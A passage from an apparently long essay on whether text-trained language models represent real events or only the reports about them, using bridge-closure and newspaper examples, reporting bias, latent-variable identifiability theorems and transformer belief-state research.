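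Here $q$ is the distribution over inferences that the agents actually make, and KL is the same measure of mismatch that appears in the training loss of a text predictor. The term before the sum is the penalty for encoding everyone's representations in a shared message. The expectation inside the sum is agent $k$'s prediction error, which is large if the barrier is surprising given the driver's picture of the situation. The last term measures how far the agent's representation is from what one would expect given the shared message. A driver who hears "closed" but pictures an open road increases this term.

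People can't merge their brains to minimize $F$, so the theory needs a way for conversation to do it. Taniguchi and colleagues use a simple game in which two agents look at the same object. The speaker proposes a name for it, sampled according to the speaker's own representation. The listener then accepts the name with probability

$$\gamma=\min\left(1,\frac{p(z^{\text{listener}}\mid m^{\text{speaker}})}{p(z^{\text{listener}}\mid m^{\text{listener}})}\right)$$

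where $m^{\text{listener}}$ is the name that the listener already uses. If the new name fits the listener's representation half as well as the old one, the listener accepts it half the time. The agents then learn from the result and swap roles. This procedure is equivalent to the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to draw samples from a probability distribution. In the long run, the names come from the distribution that a single reasoner would calculate from both agents' observations, although neither agent ever has access to the other's.

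### From a naming game to a training corpus

To apply this to language models, Taniguchi and colleagues treat a text corpus as a "fossil record" of a society's inference. Each sentence about a situation is a sample of $m$, drawn from an approximate distribution that depends on everyone's observations and actions. A language model learns the overall distribution of these samples in pretraining. Language is the only channel between people's representations and the model's, so they conclude that the model's internal space must mirror the relations among people's representations to predict the text well.

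The evidence for the game is stronger than the evidence for applying it to a corpus. Researchers have extended the game to agents with different senses, larger groups, sequences of words, and vision-language models that write captions for images. Taniguchi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Okumura and colleagues with human participants, in which the game's acceptance rule predicted fairly well how people accepted names for an object they were both looking at. That supports the rule as a description of people in a simple naming task, but it is much weaker evidence about how people write news reports. Taniguchi and colleagues treat it as an open question whether real communication carries out this kind of inference across a society, and they say that direct evidence for the collective world model remains limited. Taniguchi (2025) also presents the idea as hypothetical in *Beyond Individuals*.

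The claim that each sentence is a sample of collective inference seems to me the weakest step. Most sentences reflect the observations of one writer or a few, and nobody else has to accept a sentence before it enters a corpus. Three papers that reprint the same wire story add three samples to the corpus but no new observations of the bridge. Advertisers and liars also choose their words for reasons that have little to do with what they observed. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully address pragmatics, meaning what people use sentences to do. The hypothesis may hold better for vocabulary and common knowledge, which many people have tested against their own experience, than for individual reports.

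There is some independent evidence that language models mirror human representations. Taniguchi and colleagues point to older word models in which subtracting the vector for "UK" from the vector for "London" and adding the one for "France" gives roughly the vector for "Paris". *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses work by Abdou and colleagues, who compared the activations that color words produce in three language models with the positions of those colors in a standard color space. They found a modest but statistically significant match. The color space is based on human perception, so the result fits the hypothesis that language models mirror how colors look to people, but gives much less support to the idea that they represent the physics of light.

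Williams explains why a match like this proves less than it may seem to. Structural matches are easy to find, and some are coincidences. A model's internal structure may also help it predict text because it matches the text, and match the world only because the text does. Williams thinks a match can make something a representation of the world if the system uses it in a way that explains its success at a task, and he takes seriously the possibility that language models meet this condition. The reconstruction argument doesn't establish that they do. The word "must" in that argument is also too strong, because different hidden structures can produce the same distribution of text.

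### An error that everyone shares

We can test the theory on a society that is wrong about something. Suppose a bridge girder has a crack that nobody can detect, and everyone says the bridge is safe. Drivers observe a solid road and engineers observe normal readings, so their prediction errors are low. They all agree, so their representations also fit the shared message. The collective free energy can be as low as it would be for a sound bridge, because the world enters the formula only through the observations $x_k$, and there is no term for the girder itself. A language model that learned this society's language perfectly would predict "safe".

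If the bridge starts to sag, the observations change, prediction errors rise, and the society has a reason to revise what it says. The theory can therefore explain how the society corrects shared errors that affect what somebody observes.

The correction may be slow. Suppose an inspector measures a strange vibration and proposes the word "unsafe", but the word fits a typical listener's representation only one-ninth as well as "safe". The listener then accepts it only about 11% of the time. This caution is sensible if the listener has good evidence that the inspector lacks, but it can also make an old mistake last longer.

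*Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science* (Taniguchi, Takagi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same model to peer review, where the shared message is a scientific paper. Reviewers judge a paper by their own representations, so the published literature combines their knowledge with the author's. The model gives each scientist a parameter that can include personal bias, and assumes that the community only approximates the ideal inference. A reviewer with a different bias might catch an author's mistake, but if the two have the same bias, the review could make a false claim look better supported.

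The formula also has trouble with errors that share a source. It treats each agent's observations as independent of everyone else's, given the message and the agents' actions. Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and three engineers read the same gauge, which is right 90% of the time. If the gauge reads "safe", the probability that the bridge is safe is 90%, no matter how many people read it. A society that treated the three readings as independent would multiply the 9 to 1 odds together three times, get 729 to 1, and be more than 99.8% confident.

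The society could avoid this mistake if its message could also describe the fault, as in "the gauge is broken". But the message is the only hidden variable that the agents share, so if nobody suspects the gauge, the model cannot represent the fault. We could add a variable for the state of the girder, separate from what anyone observes or says about it. The model could then represent a case where everyone is wrong, but it would again distinguish the event from the record.

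## The case that text predictors model only the record

A theory with a separate variable for the girder can describe a society that is wrong about its bridge, but a text predictor may have no such variable. Several linguists, philosophers and psychologists accept that events and reports differ but argue that language models deal only with reports. Some of their arguments concern what training rewards, and others concern what the trained network contains. An argument about what training rewards can be sound without settling what the network contains.

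### Learning from form alone

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and it is all that a training corpus contains. Meaning, in their sense, is the relation between those marks and what people use them to communicate, which usually involves something outside language.

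*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses the thought experiment that made this argument famous. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph cable while a hyper-intelligent octopus listens in. The octopus has never seen a tree, but it learns the patterns in how they use the word "tree" well enough to imitate one of them. Then one of the people invents a catapult and tells the other about it. The skeptic expects the octopus to fail here because it can't connect the new word to anything.

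Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on whether the octopus represents the catapult, but they object to the claim that it couldn't do so even in principle. A capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. As evidence they cite work by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on sequences generated by hidden processes. The networks' activations were arranged geometrically in a way that matched the beliefs an ideal observer would have about the hidden process. So a network trained only on form can represent something behind it. But these sequences came straight from the hidden process, with no reporter in between, so the result doesn't show whether a network trained on news would model the bridge in a story or only the newsroom that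 reported it.

Another version of the objection is that a state can represent cats only if cats cause it in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause text about cats, which causes activations in the model. A similar chain leads from a bridge closure through a wire story to the network. But the existence of this chain doesn't determine whether an activation represents the closure, the story, or some other link.

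The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a test that might help decide what a concept is about. A painted mule can trigger someone's concept of a zebra, but only because zebras trigger it, so the concept is about zebras. In a text predictor, closures affect the network only because reports do, which suggests by this test that the network's states are about reports. But the same reasoning would put human perception on the side of the record too, because zebras affect people only through patterns of light on the retina, and nobody concludes that the concept of a zebra is about light.

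### Which words usually follow

Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that when we give a bare language model, without a chat system around it, the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the distribution of words in the public corpus of English text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question in the same sense that "little star" is a good answer to "Twinkle twinkle" and "the Shire" is a good answer to "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to".

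The truth of the answer about Armstrong depends on the physical world and that of the answer about Frodo on Tolkien's novels, while "little star" depends only on the words of a rhyme. Shanahan holds that these differences don't appear in what the model does, which is to generate likely words. On this view, if a sentence breaks off just before it names Rwanda's southern neighbor, knowing that the next word is probably "Burundi" is different from knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan considers it a category mistake to confuse the two, and uses the nursery rhyme to show why. Someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

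This is a correct description of the task. Shanahan then adds that the model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether the predicted words are true. That is a claim about the network, and the description of the task doesn't establish it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that such reasoning rests on a philosophical mistake. In many contexts we should expect a system to track the truth as a way of achieving some other goal, and predicting text could be such a goal. Whether language models have beliefs is then largely an empirical matter. (Levinstein and Herrmann are no enthusiasts for the existing evidence: they found that two methods of reading beliefs from activations failed to generalize in basic ways.)

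One of Shanahan's own remarks supports the reply. Shanahan writes that there is no point in looking for Frodo's descendants in the real county of Surrey. A genealogist's website about Surrey families won't list any, so a good predictor should give such a listing a low probability there. The difference between Armstrong and Frodo therefore leaves traces in the corpus that a network could use. But the network might use them only to sort documents into fiction and non-fiction, and a document's genre is a fact about the record.

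Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects the reductionist reading of the earlier paper. The claim that models don't literally have beliefs was shorthand for saying that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for a language model, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. Shanahan thinks the word was originally used in situations where someone finds something out and changes what they do or say. A person can go over to a pot and see whether it is full of water, but a simple chatbot can't. Using the word requires less caution as systems gain vision, then tools such as web search, and then real or virtual bodies.

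Many current systems have some of these abilities, but a model that has only been through text pretraining is still at the bottom of this hierarchy. Shanahan still finds it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in such a model. In the 2022 paper, he compares the model to an encyclopedia and allows that it may also encode everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia captures. So most of the argument is compatible with a network that has a variable for the closure of the bridge, and is only a reason not to call that variable a belief.

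### A simulated world made of text

The online essay *Simulators* describes models like GPT as simulators of characters and situations, and some readers took it to mean that a model simulates physical reality. On a more modest reading, the state of the simulated world is the text itself. The words "The bridge closed on", for example, are a complete state of that world, and there is no bridge in it. The model's next-token probabilities serve as the world's laws of physics, and each new token moves it forward by one step.

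Commenters debated this reading under a critical response, *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*. One argued that a predictor's abstractions usually make more sense if we treat the text as the state. The objection was that this makes the state the entire text so far. A state is normally useful because it makes the earlier history irrelevant, but any random process has this property if its state includes the whole history. The description is therefore true of every text predictor and doesn't constrain how the network calculates the probabilities. The commenter mostly agreed, and conceded that simulated characters don't exist purely in the text. Describing them requires features inferred from the text, which still aren't the actual state of our universe.

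*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* argues that a model's prediction covers every process that could have produced the text so far. Its example is a prompt that begins like a news story from New York, in which someone has seen the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. The OpenAI model code-davinci-002 gave about 90% probability to the story coming from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. The model had evidently learned more than which words follow which. But it had inferred the publication, which is part of the recorder, and it could have done so from the style alone, without any information about what McCain did.

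### Transmission and truth

Some psychologists give a different reason for thinking that language models model the record rather than the world. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, distinguish processes that seek the truth from processes that transmit what others think. A scientific theory, or a child's theory of how a toy works, makes predictions about the world, and new evidence can overturn it. Transmission faithfully passes a representation from one person to another, whether or not it fits the world. Yiu and colleagues see language models as a transmission technology, like writing, print and libraries.

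They tested this with a task about tools. Participants had to find a way to hold a hot cup of coffee without a mug sleeve. They could choose a coffee lid, which people associate with mug sleeves but which wouldn't help; a plant pot, which would work; or a succulent, which was irrelevant. In a comparison task, participants said which object went best with the mug sleeve.

| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
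|---|---|---|
| 42 children aged three to seven | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| 30 adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |

Yiu and colleagues tested five language models, including gpt-3.5-turbo and an early Claude. The models were almost as good as people at the first task but much worse at the second, where they tended to choose the coffee lid again. In related experiments, four-year-olds worked out which blocks made an unfamiliar machine light up. Language models given the children's observations in words struggled to draw the same conclusions.

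The models are several generations old, so their failures are now weak evidence about what training on text can achieve. The experiment with the machine also tested only causal inference, which is narrower than contact with the world. The models already had the observations the children had gathered but could not infer the cause from them.

It is also unclear what result would count against the view. Yiu and colleagues propose that if a large model reproduces an ability, this suggests the ability can develop through imitation. This is a sensible way to study which human abilities need direct experience. But if a newer model chose the plant pot, one could conclude either that the model had learned about heat and insulation or that people had transmitted this knowledge in their writing. Both could be true. A student who learns from a book that a girder has cracked has received a transmitted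 claim, but has still learned something about the girder.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) extend the view by comparing large models to institutions such as markets. A market price compresses a vast number of facts about supply and demand into one number, which people can use without understanding those facts. Government statistics similarly summarize populations. Farrell and colleagues think large models likewise produce incomplete but useful summaries of what people have written. They say these models invent things because they have "no conception of truth and falsity" and simply sample text and images.

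The comparison with prices doesn't support a strict division between record and world. If a frost destroys half of a coffee crop, the price of coffee rises, and someone who has never seen a coffee plant can infer a shortage from the increase. The price summarizes what traders do, and it carries information about the frost. Whether a summary of human writing also preserves information about events depends on what it leaves out. Making up facts is also not good evidence that a predictor lacks a concept of truth, since Kalai and colleagues showed that a predictor will get some facts wrong merely because those facts follow no pattern.

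A summary can contain something that no single writer stated. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites work that extracted latent knowledge about materials science from a simple word embedding model, which represents each word as a list of numbers. It also stresses that people interpreted the results and passed them on, so the example shows that text can hold such knowledge, but not that a model can recognize it as new.

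Farrell and colleagues mainly want to replace the view of large models as intelligent agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* likewise calls it a category error to see them as self-motivated agents in the making. But a system can represent parts of the world without being an agent, as a map represents a river, so one could accept this position and still think that a text predictor models bridges and not only the text about them.

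### Truth as a standard of correctness

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber et al., 2024) presents an argument that even if a network represents events, it has no beliefs about them. Carrying information isn't enough for belief, since tracks in the snow carry information about local wildlife but the snow has no beliefs about animals. Even a mental state that represents the world may not be a belief. A belief is defective if it is false, but imagining that you are a head chef isn't defective just because you aren't one.

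The argument continues that the purpose of a network's internal states in pretraining is to help assign the right probabilities to the next token. A state that does this is working as it should, even if it represents the world falsely. Hofweber and colleagues apply this explicitly to a network that models both the world and the people who write about it. A true world model will often help predict the data, but a false, simpler one might fit the data better. If every document in the corpus gave the same wrong day for a bridge closure, a network that represented the closure as happening on that day would be working as it should.

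Hofweber and colleagues think the argument has force for models trained only on text, but they don't think it covers models trained further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes higher-rated answers more likely. If the raters reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for, and those states can become beliefs. But the raters can reward only what they take to be true, and they too learn much of that from the record.

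Unlike Shanahan's claim about mechanisms, this argument is consistent with the network containing representations of events. It concerns only what would make them correct. Someone could therefore accept the argument in full and still investigate whether a network has separate variables for the closure and the report.

The argument also assumes that the goal of training sets the standard of correctness for every internal state, but evolution gives a reason to doubt this. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a theory on which a state represents whatever selection has given it the function of tracking. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and selection favored these states because they helped toads catch flies. Evolution selects for reproduction and does not separately reward accurate perception, but it seems natural to say that a toad's perception has gone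 wrong when it has such a state and nothing is there. Training might similarly give a network's state the function of tracking closures, because tracking them improves the predictions.

The comparison is limited because a toad that snaps at nothing goes hungry, while a predictor that reproduces a mistake in the corpus gets a lower loss. We could therefore say that a state has the function of tracking closures only if the closures themselves, and not just the usual mistakes about them, explain why the state improves prediction.

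### "Only trained to predict words"

A blunter objection, associated with the phrase "stochastic parrots", is that a language model learns only to predict the next word, so nothing leads it to represent anything else. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth, but they deny that the objection's conclusion follows and give four replies.

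They point out that human cognition also involves pattern recognition and statistical learning, which nobody takes to rule out understanding. Representing the world could also be an efficient way to predict words, as some grasp of physics would be for predicting a physics textbook. Both replies show that we can't infer what a network represents from its training objective alone, but neither shows that any network represents events. The third reply is that models acquire abilities nobody directly trained, such as learning a new task from a few examples in a prompt. This matters less here, since a model could learn many such tasks from patterns in text.

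The remaining reply rests on what researchers have found inside networks. Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. In another test, the training data left out all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the model did equally well on those games. A network trained only on sequences can therefore represent what the sequences are about.

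Goldstein and Levinstein also report less favorable findings, including a suggestion that the Othello model chooses its moves using thousands of separate rules rather than a few simple principles. Unlike a news report, which can be wrong about events, a list of Othello moves completely determines the position on the board. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that predictors represent only sequences, but it cannot show whether a network represents the board or "the board according to the moves", because in Othello these are the same.

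Defenders of the parrot view often point to the fluent nonsense that models write. This nonsense is a poor guide to what a model has learned, because a model can predict human writing very well and still write nonsense. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* describes a hypothetical model with an extra token that never occurs in the corpus. The model gives this token a 1% probability at each step and, once the token has appeared, repeats it forever. The extra token raises the model's loss on real text by only about 0.015 bits per token, but if the model generates 1,000 tokens, it is almost certain to fall into the loop.

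### What people don't bother to mention

Reporting bias is the most concrete argument that text predictors model only the record. People write about what they think is worth mentioning, so how often they mention something can be very different from how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), counted words in a huge collection of web text and found "murdered" more often than "inhaled" or "breathed". Anyone who used these counts to estimate how often people do each of these things would be badly wrong.

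Suppose a bridge is closed on 10% of days. The local paper mentions the bridge on 90% of the days when it is closed, but on only 2% of the days when it is open. Articles about a closed bridge appear on 9% of all days, and articles about an open one on 1.8%. About 83% of the articles therefore describe the bridge as closed, and a perfect predictor of the paper should assign "closed" that same probability. This follows from the training objective, and making the model larger won't change it.

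The network might still contain the true figure. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be most accurate about situations common in their training data, which would make an open bridge a hard case. Research on earlier models gave mixed results. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that pretrained models could partly make up for how rarely text mentions ordinary actions and properties, but overestimated very rare ones. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models had learned the typical colors, shapes, materials and sizes of things. Models trained on images as well as text did better, although reporting bias still affected them. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, but all these models were tiny by current standards, so that finding may not hold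 today.

Text could correct the bias in two ways. Some documents state the frequency outright, such as a council report that the bridge was closed for 36 days last year. Otherwise, a predictor would need to know how often the paper mentions each kind of day. It could then divide the 83% by 0.9 and the 17% by 0.02 to get odds of about 1 to 9, which is the correct 10%. With the articles alone, though, the same 83% could come from a bridge that is usually closed and a paper that mentions open and closed days equally often.

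## Whether text alone can reveal which part is event and which is report

A skeptic can extend the newspaper example to every corpus. The formula with one factor for the world and another for the reporting constrains only the total probability of each text. If the world has a single state that never changes, the reporting can account for all the variation in the text. Alternatively, the states of the world can be the texts themselves, which the recorder merely copies out. Both descriptions reproduce any corpus exactly, as do countless others between these extremes. The skeptic concludes that people impose the division between events and reporting on a corpus rather than finding it there.

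This is correct about the bare formula. Statisticians can infer more by restricting how hidden states may produce data. They usually assume independence, meaning that once the state of the bridge is fixed, two reporters who never talk to each other make unrelated mistakes. We can calculate how much this assumption recovers and where it fails with simple arithmetic.

### Three newspapers

Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed on any day. Three papers, the Courier, the Herald and the Echo, each print a line every day saying whether it is open or closed. The Courier is right 90% of the time, the Herald 80% and the Echo 70%, on open and closed days alike, and their mistakes are independent. The corpus keeps each day's lines together and contains nothing else about the bridge.

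Let $r$ be twice a paper's accuracy minus one, so that it is 1 for a paper that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. It is 0.8 for the Courier, 0.6 for the Herald and 0.4 for the Echo. If we write "closed" as +1 and "open" as −1, $r$ is the correlation between a paper's reports and the state of the bridge. The corpus contains the reports but not the bridge's actual state, so we can't calculate $r$ directly from it, but we can calculate the correlation between two papers' reports. Because the papers make mistakes independently, that correlation is the product of their $r$ values. It is 0.48 for the Courier and the Herald, 0.32 for the Courier and the Echo, and 0.24 for the Herald and the Echo.

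That gives three equations for three unknowns. To find the Courier's $r$, we multiply its two correlations, divide by the correlation between the other two papers, and take the square root:

$$r_{\text{Courier}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}}=0.8$$

The same method gives 0.6 for the Herald and 0.4 for the Echo. Someone who has never seen the bridge can therefore work out that the Courier is right 90% of the time just from how often the papers disagree. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene used this kind of reasoning to estimate each clinician's error rates when clinicians had recorded different answers from the same patients. They had no record of the true answers.

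The square root could also be negative. Values of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 give the same three correlations, so the corpus would look the same if every paper usually printed the opposite of the truth. We have to bring in an assumption, such as that newspapers are right more often than wrong, to choose between "true" and "false". (Methods that search a network's activations for truth without labelled examples face the same ambiguity.)

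Two papers wouldn't have been enough. With only the Courier and the Herald, we would have one correlation, 0.48, and two unknown accuracies. The Courier could be right 90% of the time and the Herald 80%, or the Courier could always be right and the Herald right 74% of the time.

### A wire story in place of the event

Now suppose none of the papers sends a reporter to the bridge. Each morning an agency sends them a wire story, which is right about the bridge 75% of the time. The Courier prints the opposite of the wire story by mistake on 10% of days, the Herald on 20% and the Echo on 30%. The wire stories never enter the corpus, because the agency sends them only to subscribers.

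Every combination of reports turns up exactly as often as before. For example, all three papers print "closed" on 25.5% of days, whether they watch the bridge or copy the agency. The calculation therefore gives the same answers, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. It has found a real hidden variable, but that variable is now the wire story instead of the closure, so the numbers measure how faithfully each paper copies the wire story. The Courier's correlation with the bridge itself is only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the paper is right about the bridge 70% of the time.

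More issues of the same three papers wouldn't show how often the agency is right. The corpus would be the same whether the agency is right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, and at 50% the papers carry no information about the bridge. This is a stronger argument for the skeptic than a world with one unchanging state, because it doesn't depend on an unreasonable assumption. The papers' mistakes really are independent once we fix the wire story. The method finds whatever variable makes the documents independent, and that variable need not be the event they describe.

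### What an invoice and a timetable add

Suppose the corpus also contains the contractor's invoices and the bus company's timetables. An invoice turns up for 75% of the days when the bridge is closed and, because of routine maintenance, for 25% of the days when it is open. Diverted timetables follow the same pattern. Both kinds of document then have an $r$ of 0.5 with the state of the bridge, and neither depends on the agency. The correlations are now:

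| | Courier | Herald | Echo | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 0.48 | | | |
| Echo | 0.32 | 0.24 | | |
| Invoice | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | |
| Timetable | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

We can check whether a single hidden variable with two values could explain the correlations among all five. If so, the invoice's correlations with the Courier and the Herald imply that its $r$ is √(0.20 × 0.15 / 0.48) = 0.25. The timetable's $r$ would also be 0.25, so the invoice and the timetable should correlate at 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. They correlate at 0.25, so one such variable can't explain the corpus.

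Two hidden variables fit it exactly. The three papers give an $r$ of 0.8 for the Courier, as before, while the Courier, the invoice and the timetable give √(0.20 × 0.20 / 0.25) = 0.4. So the Courier agrees strongly with the wire story and weakly with the bridge. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives the wire story's own $r$, 0.5. A reader of the corpus could therefore work out that the agency is wrong a quarter of the time without seeing a wire story or the bridge.

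A predictor can reduce its loss by making this separation. Suppose all three papers print "closed", and the predictor must estimate the chance of an invoice. If it treated the papers as independent evidence, it would put the chance of a closure at almost 99% and the chance of an invoice at 74%. But copies of a wire story can't be better evidence than the wire story itself, so the right figures are 74% for the closure and 62% for the invoice. The mistake adds an average of about 0.05 bits to the loss on that prediction, which is small but can be reduced by training.

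The calculation doesn't identify which hidden variable is the bridge, so the skeptic still has a reply. Suppose the papers do send reporters to the bridge, while the contractor and the bus company both rely on a council memo that is right 75% of the time. The corpus would again be identical, but the closure would replace the wire story and the memo would replace the closure. We can infer from the text that there are two variables that agree 75% of the time, but we need other knowledge to say which one is what happened on the river. Further documents, such as a story that credits the agency, may provide some of that knowledge, but only if we assume something about how they came to be written.

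It is also possible that neither variable is the bridge. The papers might rely on the wire story, and the contractor and bus company on the memo, while the agency and the council each try to find out whether the bridge is closed. In that case, the corpus shows only that the wire story and the memo agree 75% of the time. The wire story could be always right and the memo right 75% of the time, or the reverse, or each could be right about 85% of the time. Daily posts from drivers at the barrier would settle which of these is true, because they would depend on the closure itself and not on the agency or the council.

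### Conditions for recovering a hidden variable

The calculation with three papers is a special case of a theorem by Joseph Kruskal from the 1970s. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, restate it for hidden variables. Suppose a hidden variable has $k$ possible states, each with some chance of occurring, and we make three observations that are independent once we fix the state. For each observation, we draw up a table with one row per state, listing the probabilities of what we might observe. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number $I$ such that any $I$ of its rows are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If

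$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ge 2k+2$$

then the distribution of the observations determines all three tables and the probability of every state. Only the names of the states remain open, which is the same ambiguity as between "true" and "false".

For the bridge, $k$ is 2 and the ranks must add up to at least 6. A table with two rows has a rank of at most 2, so all three papers must have rank 2. A paper has rank 2 if its reports differ at all between open and closed days. If the Echo printed its line at random, its rank would be 1, and the sum would fall short of 6 however accurate the other two papers were.

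A corpus doesn't clearly meet the theorem's other conditions. The observations must be independent given the hidden state, but writers copy from each other. We must also know the number of hidden states in advance, but nobody gives a text predictor a list of the hidden variables behind its corpus. Allman and colleagues assume throughout that the number is known and treat finding it as a separate problem.

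Events with more possible states need more documents. Allman and colleagues extend the theorem by dividing the observations into three groups and treating each group as a single observation. They show that $2\lceil\log_2 k\rceil+1$ yes-or-no documents are enough for an event with $k$ states, which is five documents for four states and 21 for a thousand. The guarantee holds for almost all combinations of probabilities, and a combination chosen at random has zero probability of being an exception.

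Counting equations, as we did for the three papers, isn't reliable. Allman and colleagues describe an example by the statistician Leo Goodman with three hidden states and four yes-or-no observations. The model has 14 unknown numbers, and the distribution of the data supplies 15 equations. But infinitely many settings of the unknowns fit equally well, because the distributions that the model can produce have only 13 dimensions.

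*Blessing of Dependence* (2022) uses Kruskal's theorem to prove that, in a model with several hidden yes-or-no variables, the data determine the model if each hidden variable has at least three observations of its own. In the bridge example, the closure has only two, the invoice and the timetable. We could still recover it because the papers, which depend on it through the wire story, supplied a third. If the wire story had nothing to do with the bridge, we would have only the correlation between the invoice and the timetable to determine two unknowns.

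All these results start from exact knowledge of the distribution, which no finite corpus provides.

Another approach is to ask when two modellers would settle on the same hidden variable. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Alice and Bob make identical predictions about some data but may explain it with completely different variables. Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whatever Bob chose, exactly when Alice's variable meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that the parts of the data are independent given her variable. Redundancy means roughly that each part alone carries as much information about her variable as all the parts together.

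The documents about the closure of one bridge are not very redundant. If we put the papers in one pile and the invoice and timetable in another, neither pile reveals everything that the two reveal together. The documents about a national election are much more redundant, because we could discard half of them and still know who won. So good predictors should tend to agree on a variable for a well-documented event. But they should also agree on a variable for a false story that thousands of websites repeat, because it is just as redundant.

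### What an optimal predictor can ignore

A predictor in the middle of a text needs less information than a statistician could recover from a whole corpus. Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, describes exactly what it needs. Two passages belong to the same predictive state if every possible continuation has the same probability after one as after the other. An optimal predictor must distinguish passages in different predictive states and can ignore all other differences.

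Suppose all three papers have printed "closed", and nobody will write about that day again. The future text is the same whether the bridge closed or the agency made a mistake, so an optimal predictor can treat the two cases as one. If an invoice might still appear, the two cases lead to different text, and the predictor needs to estimate the probability that the bridge closed. Whether a predictor should represent an event therefore depends on whether the event can still affect the text by some route other than the reports already in it.

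When hidden states generate the text, the predictor can summarize everything it needs in a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state in view of the text so far. Each new token changes the belief state by Bayes's rule:

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the old belief state, written as a row of probabilities. The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other one while producing token $x$. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, rescales the new probabilities to add up to one.

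Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states inside trained networks. One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief state gives the probability of each hidden state. Plotted in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state, the belief states form a fractal. The researchers trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64 activations to the three probabilities. The fractal appeared in the activations and became sharper as training went on. A map fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which text, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting alone hadn't produced the fractal.

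A network might have learned this only because belief states and next-token predictions are so closely related in Mess3. The researchers therefore used another process, which produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token and differ only about later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The network had kept information that was useful only for predicting later tokens. A predictor of the bridge documents would have to do the same while an invoice might still turn up.

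These results don't refute the skeptic. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden processes generate any given distribution of sequences. They expect networks to represent beliefs about the states of a minimal one, which corresponds to a standard description of the process by its possible futures. That description would be the same whether the newspapers watched the bridge or copied the agency. The experiments also used only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a language model has, so the model could hold only a compressed version, and nobody knows what the compression would leave out.

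In a follow-up, *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on the Mess3 process to examine how they calculate belief states. Attention, which gathers information from earlier tokens, started from the average belief and added a separate correction for each token, with smaller corrections for more distant ones. The result was a different fractal, which a later part of the network turned into nearly the right belief states. If a language model processes news this way, it at first counts three copies of a wire story as three pieces of evidence, and its later layers have to correct for that.

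### Inferring a common cause

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, came closer to the newspaper example. They trained 45 transformers, each with only 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols. One symbol gave the value of a cause, plus or minus, and the other two gave the values of its effects. The symbols appeared in random order, so the network couldn't identify the cause by its position. The experiment used three alphabets with no symbols in common, and an effect matched its cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the alphabet.

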